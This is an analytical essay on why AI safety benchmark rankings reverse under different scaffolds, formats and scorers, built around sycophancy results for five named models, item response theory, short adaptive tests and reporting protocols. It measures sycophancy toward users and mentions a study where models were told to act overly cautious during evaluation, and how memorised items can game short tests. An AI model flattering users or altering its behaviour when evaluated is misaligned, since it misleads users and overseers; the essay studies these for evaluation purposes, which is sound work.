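A model is robust if its behaviour stays much the same when an evaluator changes the configuration but not the task. An evaluator can infer little about robustness from a rank reversal without knowing what caused it. Noise or a faulty scorer can reverse a ranking without any change in behaviour, and a scaffold that drops part of the question changes the task itself. Even when behaviour did change, the reversal doesn't show which of the two models changed.

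### Five explanations and how to check them

An evaluator can check the possible causes in the order below. The first two checks take little effort, and the results of the later ones are hard to interpret without them.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Run both models in both configurations on fresh items | One or both leads disappear or change sign from sample to sample |
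| Scorer | Rescore the saved responses by another method and read the unreadable ones | The order changes although the responses haven't |
| Format | Restore whatever the scaffold removed, such as answer options | The original order returns |
| A different ability | Test the suspected ability separately, for example recall without options | Models that are good at it gain under the scaffold, and the others lose |
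| A model-specific response | Give every model the same intermediate text, and repeat the test in a second version of the scaffold | The reversal remains |

If restoring the answer options brings back the original ranking, the format check has shown that removing them caused the reversal. Only the separate ability check can show that removing them turned a test of recognition into one of recall.

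The last row has its own check because each of the other four can miss a real effect. Evaluators shouldn't infer a model-specific response just because those four found nothing.

### Why did GPT-5.2 overtake Opus 4.6 on sycophancy?

The clearest reversal in Gringras's sycophancy results is between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6. Opus led by 6.5 points in direct calls but trailed by 13.6 points under map-reduce.

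Opus clearly lost ground to GPT-5.2. The swing of 20.1 points is about 4.5 standard errors, so noise can't explain all of it. A separate test on the sycophancy items also found that scaffolds affect the five models differently (p below 10<sup>−32</sup>). It is less certain that Opus was ahead originally, because its lead was only two standard errors and GPT-5.2 was ahead on the 70 multiple-choice items in the format experiment.

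The scorer is harder to rule out. A program matched each answer letter to a key, so a lenient judge isn't the problem, but unreadable answers might be. Across the three multiple-choice benchmarks, Opus's share of unreadable answers rose from 0.3% in direct calls to 5.7% under map-reduce, while GPT-5.2's stayed at about 1%. Opus's 5.7% is about 120 of 2,117 responses, all of which counted as unsafe.

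Gringras reports the rate of unreadable answers only for the three benchmarks combined. If these answers were spread evenly, dropping them would raise Opus's sycophancy score under map-reduce from 32.2% to about 34%. If they all came from the sycophancy items, the score would rise to about 42%, close to GPT-5.2's 45.8%, and most of the reversal would disappear. That extreme is unlikely, but a model might well decline to pick a letter when a question asks for its political opinion, and the program would count that refusal as agreement with the user. Someone could settle this by reading the responses.

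Format is an unlikely explanation, though Gringras tested the version of map-reduce with restored options only on BBQ and TruthfulQA. In the format experiment, removing the options raised Opus's sycophancy score by 32.9 points and GPT-5.2's by 2.9. If map-reduce had simply made the questions open-ended, Opus should have gained the most, but its score fell further than any other model's. Mistral doesn't fit either, because it gained 31.4 points from the open-ended format but only 1.2 from map-reduce. These comparisons are indirect, since the final call in map-reduce still chooses from the listed options.

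The remaining possible explanations are that the scaffold changes what the test measures and that the models respond to the scaffold differently. These are difficult to separate here because each model writes its own sub-questions under map-reduce, so the five models no longer take quite the same test.

### The changes in log-odds

Percentages make it hard to compare Opus's loss with Llama 4's gain, because Llama started near the bottom of the scale. Log-odds reduce this problem by stretching the scale near 0% and 100%. The log-odds of a score *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is zero at 50%.

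| Model | Direct calls | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | −0.04 | −0.74 | −0.70 |
| DeepSeek | −0.64 | −0.83 | −0.19 |
| Mistral | −0.74 | −0.69 | +0.05 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.30 | −0.17 | +0.13 |
| Llama 4 | −2.09 | −0.86 | +1.23 |

Opus's loss (16.8 percentage points) and Llama's gain (18.8) are about the same size, but in log-odds Llama's change is 1.75 times as large. Llama's odds of resisting the user's opinion more than tripled, while Opus's halved.

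Gringras presents this contrast between Opus and Llama as the clearest sign that models respond differently to a scaffold. But high and low scores could also converge if discrimination fell equally for every model, and four of the five models did end up within 3.6 points of each other.

GPT-5.2 is the exception, finishing 12.4 points above the next model, a gap of about four standard errors. If the benchmark had only stopped distinguishing between models, Opus could have fallen to GPT-5.2's level, but not far below it. GPT-5.2's nearly unchanged score is therefore better evidence of a model-specific response than Llama's large gain.

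### Did the sub-questions repeat the user's views?

Gringras's main hypothesis is that the call that splits the question into sub-questions sometimes copies the user's politics, values or opinions into them. The table shows how often each model did this and how often its final answer resisted the user's view.

| Model | Items with copied views | Resisted when no views were copied | Resisted when views were copied |
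|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 50.4% | 46.0% | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.9% | 47.0% | 42.3% |
| DeepSeek | 58.0% | 34.8% | 27.2% |
| Mistral | 29.8% | 35.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama 4 | 25.8% | 35.8% | 12.4% |

Opus and GPT-5.2 are almost level when the sub-questions leave out the user's views, and GPT-5.2 leads by 23.6 points when they include them. The data can't show that copying the user's views caused the reversal, because the columns cover different items and a model may copy those views most often on the items where they are hardest to resist.

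Comparing each item with the same model's direct answer removes part of this problem. Across the five models, sycophancy fell by 4.3 points from direct calls to map-reduce when no views were copied, and rose by 6.2 points when views were copied. The two groups differ by 14.4 points under map-reduce, but about 4 of those points were already present in direct calls, where no copying could have occurred.

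The remaining 10 points are still not proof, because the groups also differ in which models they contain. Opus and DeepSeek, the two models that did worse under map-reduce, account for more than half of the cases with copied views. The final call also sees the full description of the user whether or not the sub-questions repeat it.

Llama's results show that copying can't fully explain the reversal. Llama resisted 11.0% of the time in direct calls and 35.8% under map-reduce when no views were copied. Sub-questions that leave out the user's views may have helped Llama, while Opus did about as well with them as in direct calls.

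Models that copied more also tended to lose more on sycophancy (rank correlation 0.90, p = 0.037), but the correlation is based on five models. Gringras suggests a "sophistication penalty", in which models that break up a task more thoroughly carry over more of the user's description. The study didn't measure thoroughness, so the explanation is a guess.

An evaluator could test the copying explanation directly by writing one set of sub-questions for each item in two versions, one with the user's views and one without, and giving both to every model. If Opus did worse only when the views were included, copying would be a cause. If GPT-5.2 still led clearly on both versions, copying couldn't be the full explanation.

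### Depth of encoding

Gringras uses the term "depth of encoding" for how well a measured property holds up when the evaluator changes the answer format, the scaffold or the review instructions. Gringras uses it to rank properties, such as truthfulness, rather than models. Sycophancy ranks as the shallowest, with the largest format gap (19.6 points), and scaffolds can move it in either direction. Factual recall about AI is the stable comparison, with a format gap of −1.0 and no significant loss in any of 18 combinations of model and scaffold. Gringras says the term describes a pattern but doesn't explain it.

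Across 23 combinations of model and benchmark, higher scores in direct calls went with larger losses under map-reduce, but the evidence for this pattern is weak. The rank correlation is −0.41, with a p-value of 0.0495, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The 23 combinations also aren't independent, because they come from only six models and four benchmarks. The pattern fits poorly with the theory that a high score is a sign of deep encoding, since high scores should then have been the steadiest.

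The direct score also appears in both quantities, because the change is the map-reduce score minus the direct score. This alone can create a negative correlation. If the two sets of scores have the same spread and a correlation of *r*, the correlation between the direct score and the change is

−√((1 − *r*)/2)

An *r* of 0.66 gives −0.41. The match is rough because the formula applies to ordinary correlations, not rank correlations, but it shows that Gringras's result could arise simply because direct scores predict map-reduce scores imperfectly.

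Factual recall was also less stable than its nearly unchanged average. Under map-reduce, 30.9% of its answers switched between right and wrong, more than on any other benchmark, but the switches in each direction almost cancelled out. About 27% of the sycophancy answers also switched.

There are at least three other explanations for the pattern:

- **Item difficulty.** The sycophancy questions may simply be harder. Gringras points out that TruthfulQA and factual recall had similar multiple-choice scores but different format effects. But two benchmarks with the same average can contain very different items. A fair test would match items by difficulty across properties.
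- **Bounded scales.** BBQ scored 94.3% in multiple choice, so it could gain at most 5.7 points in the open-ended format. It gained 4.8. In log-odds, BBQ's format gap is about 2.0 and sycophancy's is about 0.8, so sycophancy is no longer the most sensitive to format. BBQ's figure is imprecise because it depends on five failures in the open-ended version.
- **Regression to the mean.** A score that is high partly by luck will tend to be lower next time. With 500 items, luck is worth only about 2 points, far too little to explain Opus's loss of 16.8. But a model can also score well because a particular prompt happens to suit it, and it may lose that advantage when the prompt changes.

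### Is a robust model robust on every test?

Gringras's data show no sign that a model whose score is steady on one benchmark is also steady on others, as it should be if robustness were a general trait. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each model's highest and lowest scores across the four configurations.

| Model | Sycophancy | Average of the other three benchmarks |
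|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3.4 | 21.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek | 11.0 | 33.3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 18.0 | 15.6 |
| Llama 4 | 19.0 | 11.8 |

Mistral is the steadiest model on sycophancy but the second least steady on the rest, while Llama is the least steady on sycophancy and the steadiest on the rest. Five models are too few to establish that steadiness on sycophancy goes with unsteadiness on the rest, but these results give no reason to expect a model that is steady on one to be steady on the other.

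A model that is robust to one kind of change may not be robust to another. GPT-5.2 had the smallest format gap on sycophancy, but it lost 13.0 points on BBQ when reviewers searched aggressively for bias, more than any model except Mistral. Opus had the largest format gap but lost the fewest points under that review, 2.3.

A steady score isn't necessarily a good one, either. Mistral resisted the user's opinion about a third of the time in every configuration.

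### Giving scaffolds their own parameters

Psychometrics, the science of testing people, has methods for finding out whether a change of conditions affects all items and all test-takers alike. One is a test for differential item functioning, where test-takers of equal ability have different chances of passing an item. The analyst estimates ability from the other items, matches people from two groups on that ability, and compares how they do on the suspect item. In the two-parameter model, this adds one term:

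ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *a*(θ − *b*) + δ*g*

Here *g* is 0 for the first group and 1 for the second. If δ is zero, the item works the same way for both.

An analyst can study a scaffold by treating direct calls and map-reduce as the two groups. Suppose map-reduce makes most sycophancy items 0.5 units harder but makes the political ones 1.5 units harder. The extra 1.0 is differential item functioning. The method needs some anchor items whose difficulty the scaffold is known not to change. Without them, the analyst can't tell whether the items became harder or the models became less able.

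Many-facet models were designed for exams in which some examiners mark more strictly than others. They give each examiner a strictness parameter, and a scaffold can take the examiner's place:

ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = θ<sub>model</sub> − *b*<sub>item</sub> − *c*<sub>scaffold</sub> + *d*<sub>model,scaffold</sub>

The parameter *c* is how much harder the scaffold makes every item. The last term, *d*, is how much the scaffold's effect on each model differs from that common effect. Only *d* can change the models' expected order, just as only the pairing term can in Bulut's analysis of coding agents.

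The log-odds table gives a crude version of this calculation. Map-reduce raised the five models' log-odds by 0.11 on average. Subtracting that average leaves Opus at −0.81, Llama at +1.13 and GPT-5.2 at +0.03. By this measure, GPT-5.2 passed Opus because Opus fell, while GPT-5.2's own change was close to the average. The calculation treats all 500 items as equally difficult, which a proper fit would not do.

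Gringras's registered plan came close to a proper fit because it specified a regression with terms for the model and the scaffold and a random term for each item, which amounts to a one-parameter many-facet model. Gringras later replaced it with a regression that has no item terms and only adjusts its standard errors for repeated items. Li, Fan and Zhuang list an item-level model of this kind as future work for SafetyRepro. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected only one response per model and item, so their data can't separate a scaffold's effect from a model's.

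Their study includes a simpler tool, the person-fit statistic, which measures how surprising a model's pattern of passes and failures is, given its estimated ability. A model that fails easy items and passes hard ones gets a poor fit even if its total score looks normal.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the person-fit statistic on models they had told to be as cautious as possible during an evaluation. With the threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary models, it flagged 90% of runs in which the model was cautious in only one category of harm, but only 35% of runs in which it was cautious throughout. Person-fit could therefore flag a scaffold that disrupts certain items, but it would often miss one that shifts them all, and it can't show what went wrong.

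### What does a safety score measure?

Most of these methods assume that a model has a stable underlying tendency, which each benchmark measures with some error. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states this as a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, a reversal is a measurement problem, and better test items or a correction for the scaffold should recover the true order. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are cautious about how much their own results support it. They say the names of their three factors summarize which scores correlate, and that the factors may not be validated traits.

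Li, Fan and Zhuang conclude that a claim such as "model A is safer than model B" describes each model together with its harness, not the models alone. This view requires no assumption about hidden tendencies, and it fits their finding that changing the harness settings can reverse the order of at least one pair of models on every benchmark. But if every combination of model and harness simply has its own score, a test in one scaffold gives a buyer no information about results in another. That seems too pessimistic, since Opus ranked first in all four of Gringras's configurations among the five models with scores on every benchmark.

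A third view is that "ability" is the wrong concept for much of what safety benchmarks test. In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) distinguish capabilities from propensities. A capability is a disposition that shows in how behaviour changes as a task gets harder, while a propensity shows in how behaviour changes with incentives, such as the prospect of disappointing a user by refusing.

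They compare both to fragility. An engineer measures how fragile a glass is by finding the force that breaks it, not by counting how many glasses broke in an arbitrary set of accidents. In their view, IRT makes a mistake similar to counting breakages, because it infers difficulty from the pattern of passes and failures without first identifying and measuring what makes the behaviour more likely.

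The distinction fits Gringras's benchmarks quite well. Picking the true answer on TruthfulQA depends largely on capability, and it is harder without the answer options. The sycophancy items call for opinions, so difficulty in the usual sense hardly applies.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, offer a formula for propensities. Ordinary IRT assumes that more of the trait is always better, but too much caution can be as bad as too little. They therefore give each item an ideal band, from *b<sub>l</sub>* to *b<sub>u</sub>*, and multiply two curves:

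*P* = *A* × σ(*a*(θ − *b<sub>l</sub>*)) × σ(*a*(*b<sub>u</sub>* − θ))

Here σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)). The first curve rises with θ and the second falls, so the chance of success rises to a peak and then drops. The constant *A* sets the peak to 1, and the slope *a* is steeper for narrow bands. If the upper limit is infinite, the formula reduces to the ordinary two-parameter model.

When an item's response curve is hill-shaped, a scaffold can reverse a ranking even if only one trait matters and the scaffold shifts every model equally on it. For example, on an item with a band from −1 to 1 and a basic steepness of 1, model A has a propensity of 0 and passes 100% of the time, while model B has a propensity of −1.5 and passes 23% of the time. A scaffold that raises both propensities by 1.5 moves A to 1.5 and B to 0, so A now passes 23% of the time and B passes 100%.

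This can't explain the sycophancy reversal. On those items, disagreeing with the user always earns the point, so a model that contradicted everyone would score 100%. The band has no upper limit, so the ordinary model applies. A hill-shaped curve would suit a test that also penalised needless disagreement.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues name sycophancy as a propensity but didn't test it. They tested four others, including risk aversion and the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge, by telling models to show each one at seven levels from −3 to +3. For most combinations of model and propensity, the correlation between the instructed and measured levels was at least 0.9. A small Qwen 3 reasoning model was one of the exceptions, with a correlation of 0.30 for introversion. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) proposes applying the same method to a general set of propensities.

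So far, considering a model's propensities as well as its capabilities has brought only a small practical gain. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted which questions a model would get right and measured the accuracy of those predictions by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding propensities raised AUROC by 0.019 on benchmarks the predictor had not seen and by a negligible 0.0015 on familiar ones.

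The second and third views differ partly over whether the scaffold is part of the system being tested. If it is, each combination of model and scaffold has its own disposition and needs its own test. If the scaffold is instead part of the model's circumstances, an evaluator can ask which feature of it matters and measure how the model's behaviour changes with that feature. If two models' curves cross, neither model is less sycophantic in general, but the crossing point would show which one to prefer in a given scaffold.

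Gringras's count of copied views is a rough first attempt at such a curve. Sycophancy rose as the sub-questions included more kinds of view, up to two. It fell from 86.5% with two kinds to 78.4% with all three, but that drop is based on only 37 cases. To get the kind of measurement Voudouris and colleagues want, an evaluator would have to set the number of views in advance instead of leaving it to the model.

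## What benchmark design would give stable rankings?

Benchmark designers want model rankings that hold when someone else changes the scaffold, format or scorer. No single design achieves this, because each one removes only some of the reasons rankings flip.

| Design | Reversals it can prevent | Reversals it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| More items, harder items or adaptive selection | Those due to noise | Those due to scorers, formats or scaffolds |
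| Corrected answer keys | Those due to items that penalise the better model | All others |
| The full question and instructions in every call | Those due to lost text | Those due to other parts of the scaffold |
| A separate score for each property | Those due to how a composite weights its benchmarks | Those within one property |
| Every model run in every scaffold and format | None, but it shows where reversals occur | All |

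If two models really respond differently to a scaffold, the resulting ranking reversal is correct. A benchmark can measure and report it, but shouldn't try to remove it.

### Adaptive and fixed short tests

In adaptive testing, each response determines which question comes next. Hofmann and colleagues brought the method from education to language models, and Spagliardi and colleagues applied it to safety benchmarks. It requires estimates of every item's difficulty and discrimination, which come from models that have already taken the whole benchmark. To test a new model, the evaluator then:

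1. assumes that the model has average ability, which is 0 on the usual scale
2. calculates the Fisher information of each unused item at that ability and asks the most informative one
3. scores the response and updates the estimate of ability
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out.

Suppose a benchmark has items spaced half a unit apart in difficulty, all with a discrimination of 2. The most informative item is then the one whose difficulty is closest to the current estimate of the model's ability.

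| Step | Estimate before | Difficulty of the chosen item | Response | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.0 | Safe | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.5 | Safe | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.0 | Unsafe | 0.64 |

Each estimate is the most probable ability given the responses so far, assuming abilities follow a bell curve centered on 0. After three items, the standard error is still about 0.5.

A fixed short test gives every model the same few items. Spagliardi and colleagues' best method based on item response theory builds this test one item at a time, always adding the item that most reduces the total standard error across the calibration models. Choosing the items with the most total information can work badly. On Anthropic Red Team, the ranking from 51 items chosen that way had a correlation of only 0.68 with the full benchmark's ranking, worse than random selection. The most informative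 items probably all separate the same few models.

### How well do short tests work?

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated their items on three quarters of their models and tested them on the rest. About ten adaptively selected items recovered the rankings on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94, and estimated the full scores with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. With 50 items, random selection estimated the scores at least as well as adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

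Fixed 25-item tests, one for each of three factors, recovered the rankings with correlations of 0.94 for refusal strictness, 0.83 for truthfulness and 0.89 for contextual harm. Randomly chosen items gave correlations of 0.90, 0.67 and 0.87, so careful selection made a large difference only for truthfulness.

Spagliardi and colleagues looked for the smallest adaptive test that reached a correlation of 0.90 with the full ranking. The table shows how the other methods did with the same number of items.

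| Benchmark | Items in full | Items used | Adaptive | Fixed test | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| WMDP-Bio | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | Over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

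On SafetyBench, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while the adaptive test had not reached it when the search stopped at about 3,000. Inaccurate item estimates may explain the difference. Spagliardi and colleagues held out ten of the 29 models for testing, which left 19 to estimate the parameters of more than 11,000 items. With so few models, an adaptive test tends to choose items that only appear to discriminate well.

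A short test can have a correlation of 0.91, above the 0.90 standard, and still rank the wrong model first. If ten models swap places in pairs, first with second, third with fourth and so on, the new ranking still has a correlation of 0.94 with the old one.

Ten items are also too few to separate models of similar ability. Even if every item has a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty that perfectly matches the models' ability, the estimated gap between two models has a standard error of about 0.45. An evaluator would need about 90 such items to make a gap of 0.3 equal to two standard errors. Adaptive tests do well in these studies partly because the models range from very weak to very strong.

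### The main objection to short tests

Both studies judge a short test by how well it reproduces the full benchmark's results in the same configuration. A short test can therefore do well by this measure even if the ranking it reproduces changes under different scaffolding. For example, a test calibrated on direct calls could match Gringras's sycophancy ranking perfectly, with Opus 4.6 first, but a company using map-reduce would still find GPT-5.2 ahead.

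Adaptive selection could add a new cause of reversals. If the item estimates come from direct calls and the scaffold makes some items much harder, a model that receives those items will look less safe than it is, while another model may never get them. A fixed test seems better for comparisons across scaffolds because both models answer the same items, which avoids this problem and also cancels some of the noise in the gap between them.

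Item estimates also go out of date, because newer models may pass nearly all the items that separated the models in the calibration group. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that a successful short test doesn't show that its items will stay informative for future models, or that the full benchmark predicts safety in deployment. The designer therefore has to add harder items and recalibrate periodically. Spagliardi and colleagues think this effort is worthwhile for expensive tests that evaluators repeat often. For a single evaluation, they suggest running the whole benchmark.

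Removing bad items is a simpler improvement. Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 of their 20,986 items because every generative model gave the same answer, so the items couldn't help rank those models. Most were items that all the models got right, and many tested safety.

Land and Bikel also found three common sources of wrong answer keys. Some benchmarks apply a mechanical rule, such as marking a response correct because it has the required format. Others copy errors from an older dataset, and some questions have no single best answer. A designer can repeat this audit whenever enough new models have taken the test.

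### Testing every model in every scaffold

The best way to detect reversals caused by scaffolds is a crossed design, in which every model answers the same items in every scaffold and format. This design still needs anchor items, whose difficulty stays the same in every scaffold. Exam boards use questions that appear in several versions of an exam as anchors. A good anchor for scaffolds would be a short question that every scaffold passes unchanged to each model call.

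Suppose an evaluator fits separate IRT models to the direct-call and map-reduce results, setting the average ability of the tested models to 0 each time. Under map-reduce, the anchor items appear 0.2 units harder and the multiple-choice items 1.0 unit harder. If the anchors are unchanged, their 0.2 shift must come from a fall in the tested models' average ability, and the multiple-choice items became only 0.8 units harder, perhaps because the workers never saw the options.

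The result depends on that assumption. Anchors can become harder even when the scaffold passes them word for word to every model call, for example if the scaffold's own instructions distract the model. The evaluator should choose the anchors before seeing any results and drop any that behave very differently from the rest.

Calibrating every item separately in each scaffold would take a lot of responses. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' design, with 192 models and 5,255 items, requires about a million in one configuration. A compromise that needs fewer is to keep the item estimates from direct calls, use the anchors to estimate one overall shift for each scaffold, and recalibrate only the items that clearly don't fit.

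### How many benchmarks would a general ranking need?

Gringras's estimate of G, the reliability of the models' average scores, was 0.251 with four benchmarks. If the number of benchmarks grows by a factor of *k*, the new coefficient is approximately

G<sub>*k*</sub> = *k*G / (1 + (*k* − 1)G)

Solving for *k* gives the increase needed to reach a target reliability *R*:

*k* = *R*(1 − G) / (G(1 − *R*))

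A reliability of 0.8 would require *k* = (0.8 × 0.749)/(0.251 × 0.2) = 11.9, or about 48 benchmarks. This number depends heavily on the starting estimate.

| Starting estimate of G | Benchmarks behind it | Benchmarks needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (lower end of the interval) | 4 | No number is enough |
| 0.251 (main estimate) | 4 | 48 |
| 0.37 (fit that includes Gemini 3 Pro) | 4 | 28 |
| 0.58 (sycophancy left out) | 3 | 9 |
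| 0.879 (upper end of the interval) | 4 | 3 |

At the upper end of the interval, Gringras's four benchmarks are more than enough, so 48 is too uncertain a number to plan a benchmark suite around.

The formula assumes that the new benchmarks resemble the old ones and that all the error shrinks in proportion to their number. The second assumption isn't quite right, because adding benchmarks doesn't reduce the error from testing only a few scaffolds. But that error seems small in this average. For 12 benchmarks, the formula gives 0.50, close to Gringras's projection of 0.51 with twice as many scaffolds.

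An easier solution is to rank models on a narrower property. An evaluator who ranks models only on refusing harmful requests, for example, doesn't need dozens of benchmarks on bias and truthfulness.

### Reporting ranks with their uncertainty

Most rankings give each model an exact place even when the scores can't support one. A benchmark designer could instead publish the range of places each model might hold. A model's best possible place is one more than the number of models clearly ahead of it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number clearly behind it.

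The table does this for Gringras's overall scores. With ten pairs to compare, a gap counts as clear only if it is at least about 2.8 standard errors, or 3.5 to 3.6 points.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2–4 | 2–5 | 2–5 | 1–4 |
| Mistral | 2–4 | 2–5 | 2–5 | 1–4 |
| DeepSeek | 2–5 | 2–5 | 2–5 | 5 |
| Llama 4 | 4–5 | 2–5 | 2–5 | 1–4 |

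By this standard, no model clearly leads another in one configuration and clearly trails it in another. The four rankings no longer contradict each other, but they also lose most of their order. The table also leaves out a real change of 16 points in the gap between DeepSeek and Llama 4 under map-reduce. Designers should therefore publish the gaps and their intervals alongside the ranges.

A simpler format puts tied models into tiers, but ties don't always sort models into separate groups. In direct calls, for example, DeepSeek is tied with both GPT-5.2 and Llama 4, but GPT-5.2 is clearly ahead of Llama 4.

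### Both treatments of unreadable answers

Gringras recommends publishing every multiple-choice score twice, once with unreadable answers counted as unsafe and once with them excluded. Among the five models with complete data, this choice alone reverses the ranking of one pair in each configuration.

| Configuration | Unreadable answers counted as unsafe | Unreadable answers dropped |
|---|---|---|
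| Direct | Mistral 71.6%, DeepSeek 71.3% | DeepSeek 73.6%, Mistral 72.6% |
| ReAct | GPT-5.2 76.7%, DeepSeek 75.2% | DeepSeek 77.8%, GPT-5.2 77.5% |
| Multi-agent critic | GPT-5.2 73.1%, DeepSeek 71.9% | DeepSeek 74.7%, GPT-5.2 73.9% |
| Map-reduce | Llama 4 62.4%, Mistral 60.5% | Mistral 63.2%, Llama 4 62.9% |

All these gaps are small enough to be noise, so comparing the two methods mostly shows which models are too close to rank. The choice of method can also change the size of a scaffold effect. For example, Opus loses 14.7 points under map-reduce by the first method and 10.7 by the second.

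### Formats, flip rates and scorecards

Gringras would also require every safety benchmark to report both multiple-choice and open-ended scores, and calls a score in only one format uninterpretable. That goes too far, since a multiple-choice score is informative about a product that makes multiple-choice decisions. But a claim about a model's safety in general should hold in both formats. To separate the effect of the format from that of the scorer, the evaluator should have the LLM judge score the multiple-choice responses too.

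Li, Fan and Zhuang propose reporting the flip rate, the share of configurations in which the usual loser of a pair comes out ahead. This works only if the evaluator names the configurations in advance. They did so, except for one of the smaller sets, which they chose after looking at the results and used as a robustness check. Counting only clear leads would make the rate more useful, because near-ties would not inflate it.

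They also offer a measure for pass marks. If a model passes in a share *p* of *n* configurations, the share of configuration pairs that give opposite verdicts is

2*n*/(*n* − 1) × *p*(1 − *p*)

If a model passes in 36 of 48 configurations, two regulators who picked different configurations at random would disagree 38% of the time about whether it passes.

Gringras's proposed scorecard combines a table of scores by benchmark and configuration with the "number needed to harm", the average number of queries it takes for a scaffold to produce one extra unsafe response. This number is 14 for map-reduce. It is easy to understand but unstable for small effects. For ReAct it is 133, but the interval for the loss in score, 0.2 to 1.2 points, corresponds to a range of about 83 to 500 queries. The number needed to harm also measures only the change from direct calls, so it can't show which model is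 safer. Llama 4 had the lowest overall score of the five models in direct calls, but it has no number needed to harm under map-reduce because its score rose slightly.

### Checking what each call receives

An evaluator can search a scaffold's logs to count how many calls contained the answer options and how many contained the benchmark's instructions. Gringras wants audits of AI agents to include this check and says it takes little effort.

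Searching for both the instructions and the answer options is necessary. In a pilot on TruthfulQA, Gringras compared map-reduce with the Recursive Language Model, a framework in which the model decides how to split a long text. Map-reduce passed on the instructions but dropped the options. The Recursive Language Model kept the options in 87.9% of DeepSeek's calls in one condition but replaced the benchmark's instructions in every call. A search for the options alone would have missed the replaced instructions.

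Reading some raw prompts and responses is just as important. In Gringras's study, reading the responses revealed that the scorer wrongly counted the word "I" as an answer. Checking whether the main findings held under hundreds of combinations of statistical choices did not reveal this error.

The evaluator should also confirm which model is answering, to avoid mix-ups like the one with Gemini in Gringras's data. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe a possible safeguard. They resent 500 selected items to each of 16 model services and compared the responses with earlier ones. The comparison correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. This method can signal a possible change of model, though it can't prove that a service runs exactly the same one.

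### What current standards require

According to Gringras, neither the EU AI Act nor the January 2026 draft of NIST AI 800-2 requires paired formats or tests in scaffolds. NIST AI 800-2 is the US standards agency's guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models. The draft was open for comment until the end of March, so later versions may require more. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, but a developer could meet that requirement in many ways.

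Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use scaffolds when they test for dangerous capabilities. Gringras argues that they should also use them to produce the bias, truthfulness and sycophancy scores in their model cards. This is reasonable, because people will often use the model through a scaffold.

Papers also often omit basic details. An audit that Gringras cites found that only 18.4% of 4,766 academic papers evaluating language models stated when the evaluation took place. Li, Fan and Zhuang provide a template for recording the harness settings next to each score, but admit that a developer could still choose favourable settings and disclose them. An independent body should therefore choose the configurations, or at least publish them before testing begins.

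### Cost, gaming and buyers' own tests

A benchmark can test more configurations if it uses fewer items in each. Running 100 items in eight configurations takes as many responses as running 800 items in one. But if the items are equally informative, each configuration's score has a standard error 2.8 times as large. Choosing the items carefully recovers part of the lost precision.

Short tests are also easier to game. On a 25-item test, a model that has learned the answer to one item gains 4 points, compared with 0.2 points on a 500-item benchmark. Adaptive tests draw on a larger pool, but they tend to reuse the same highly discriminating items. A designer can keep the current items private and publish them after retiring them. This makes cheating harder, but it prevents outsiders from finding errors in the answer key while the test is in use.

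It makes more sense for buyers to choose two or three candidates using published scores from a similar configuration, and then test those in their own, than to ignore rankings and test every model. Only a test in the buyer's own configuration measures the system they will use, so it should decide close cases. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between safety scores of 90% and 85%, a buyer needs about 680 items per model if the responses are independent. Comparing six models would take more than 4,000 responses, and the buyer could still make the same mistakes with scorers and missing options.

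### A protocol for comparing two models

Suppose a company is choosing between models A and B for a system that splits customer complaints into sub-tasks. It wants to know which model relies less on stereotypes. The company could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the claim to be tested, the configurations, the scoring rules and the smallest gap that would affect the decision, here 4 points.
2. Choose 800 bias questions that neither model passes almost every time, and check their answer keys. Add 100 short anchor questions that the scaffold passes on unchanged.
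3. Run both models on the same questions in direct calls and in the company's scaffold, with and without answer options. This takes 7,200 responses.
4. Search the logs for missing options and instructions, and confirm that each service is running the right model.
5. Score unreadable answers both ways. Have people check a sample of the judge's labels without knowing which model wrote the responses.
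6. Repeat a sample of the questions to see how much the scores change when nothing else does.
7. Calculate A's lead in each configuration, and investigate any clear reversal by repairing one part of the scaffold at a time.

Because both models answer the same questions, only the questions on which exactly one of them is safe affect the gap. If A alone is safe on *u* of *n* questions and B alone on *v*, then A's lead is (*u* − *v*)/*n* and its standard error is

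√(*u* + *v* − (*u* − *v*)²/*n*) / *n*

These invented results are for the 800 bias questions.

| Configuration | Only A safe | Only B safe | A's lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, with options | 72 | 32 | +5.0 | +2.5 to +7.5 |
| Direct, open-ended | 50 | 26 | +3.0 | +0.9 to +5.1 |
| Scaffold, with options | 48 | 84 | −4.5 | −7.3 to −1.7 |
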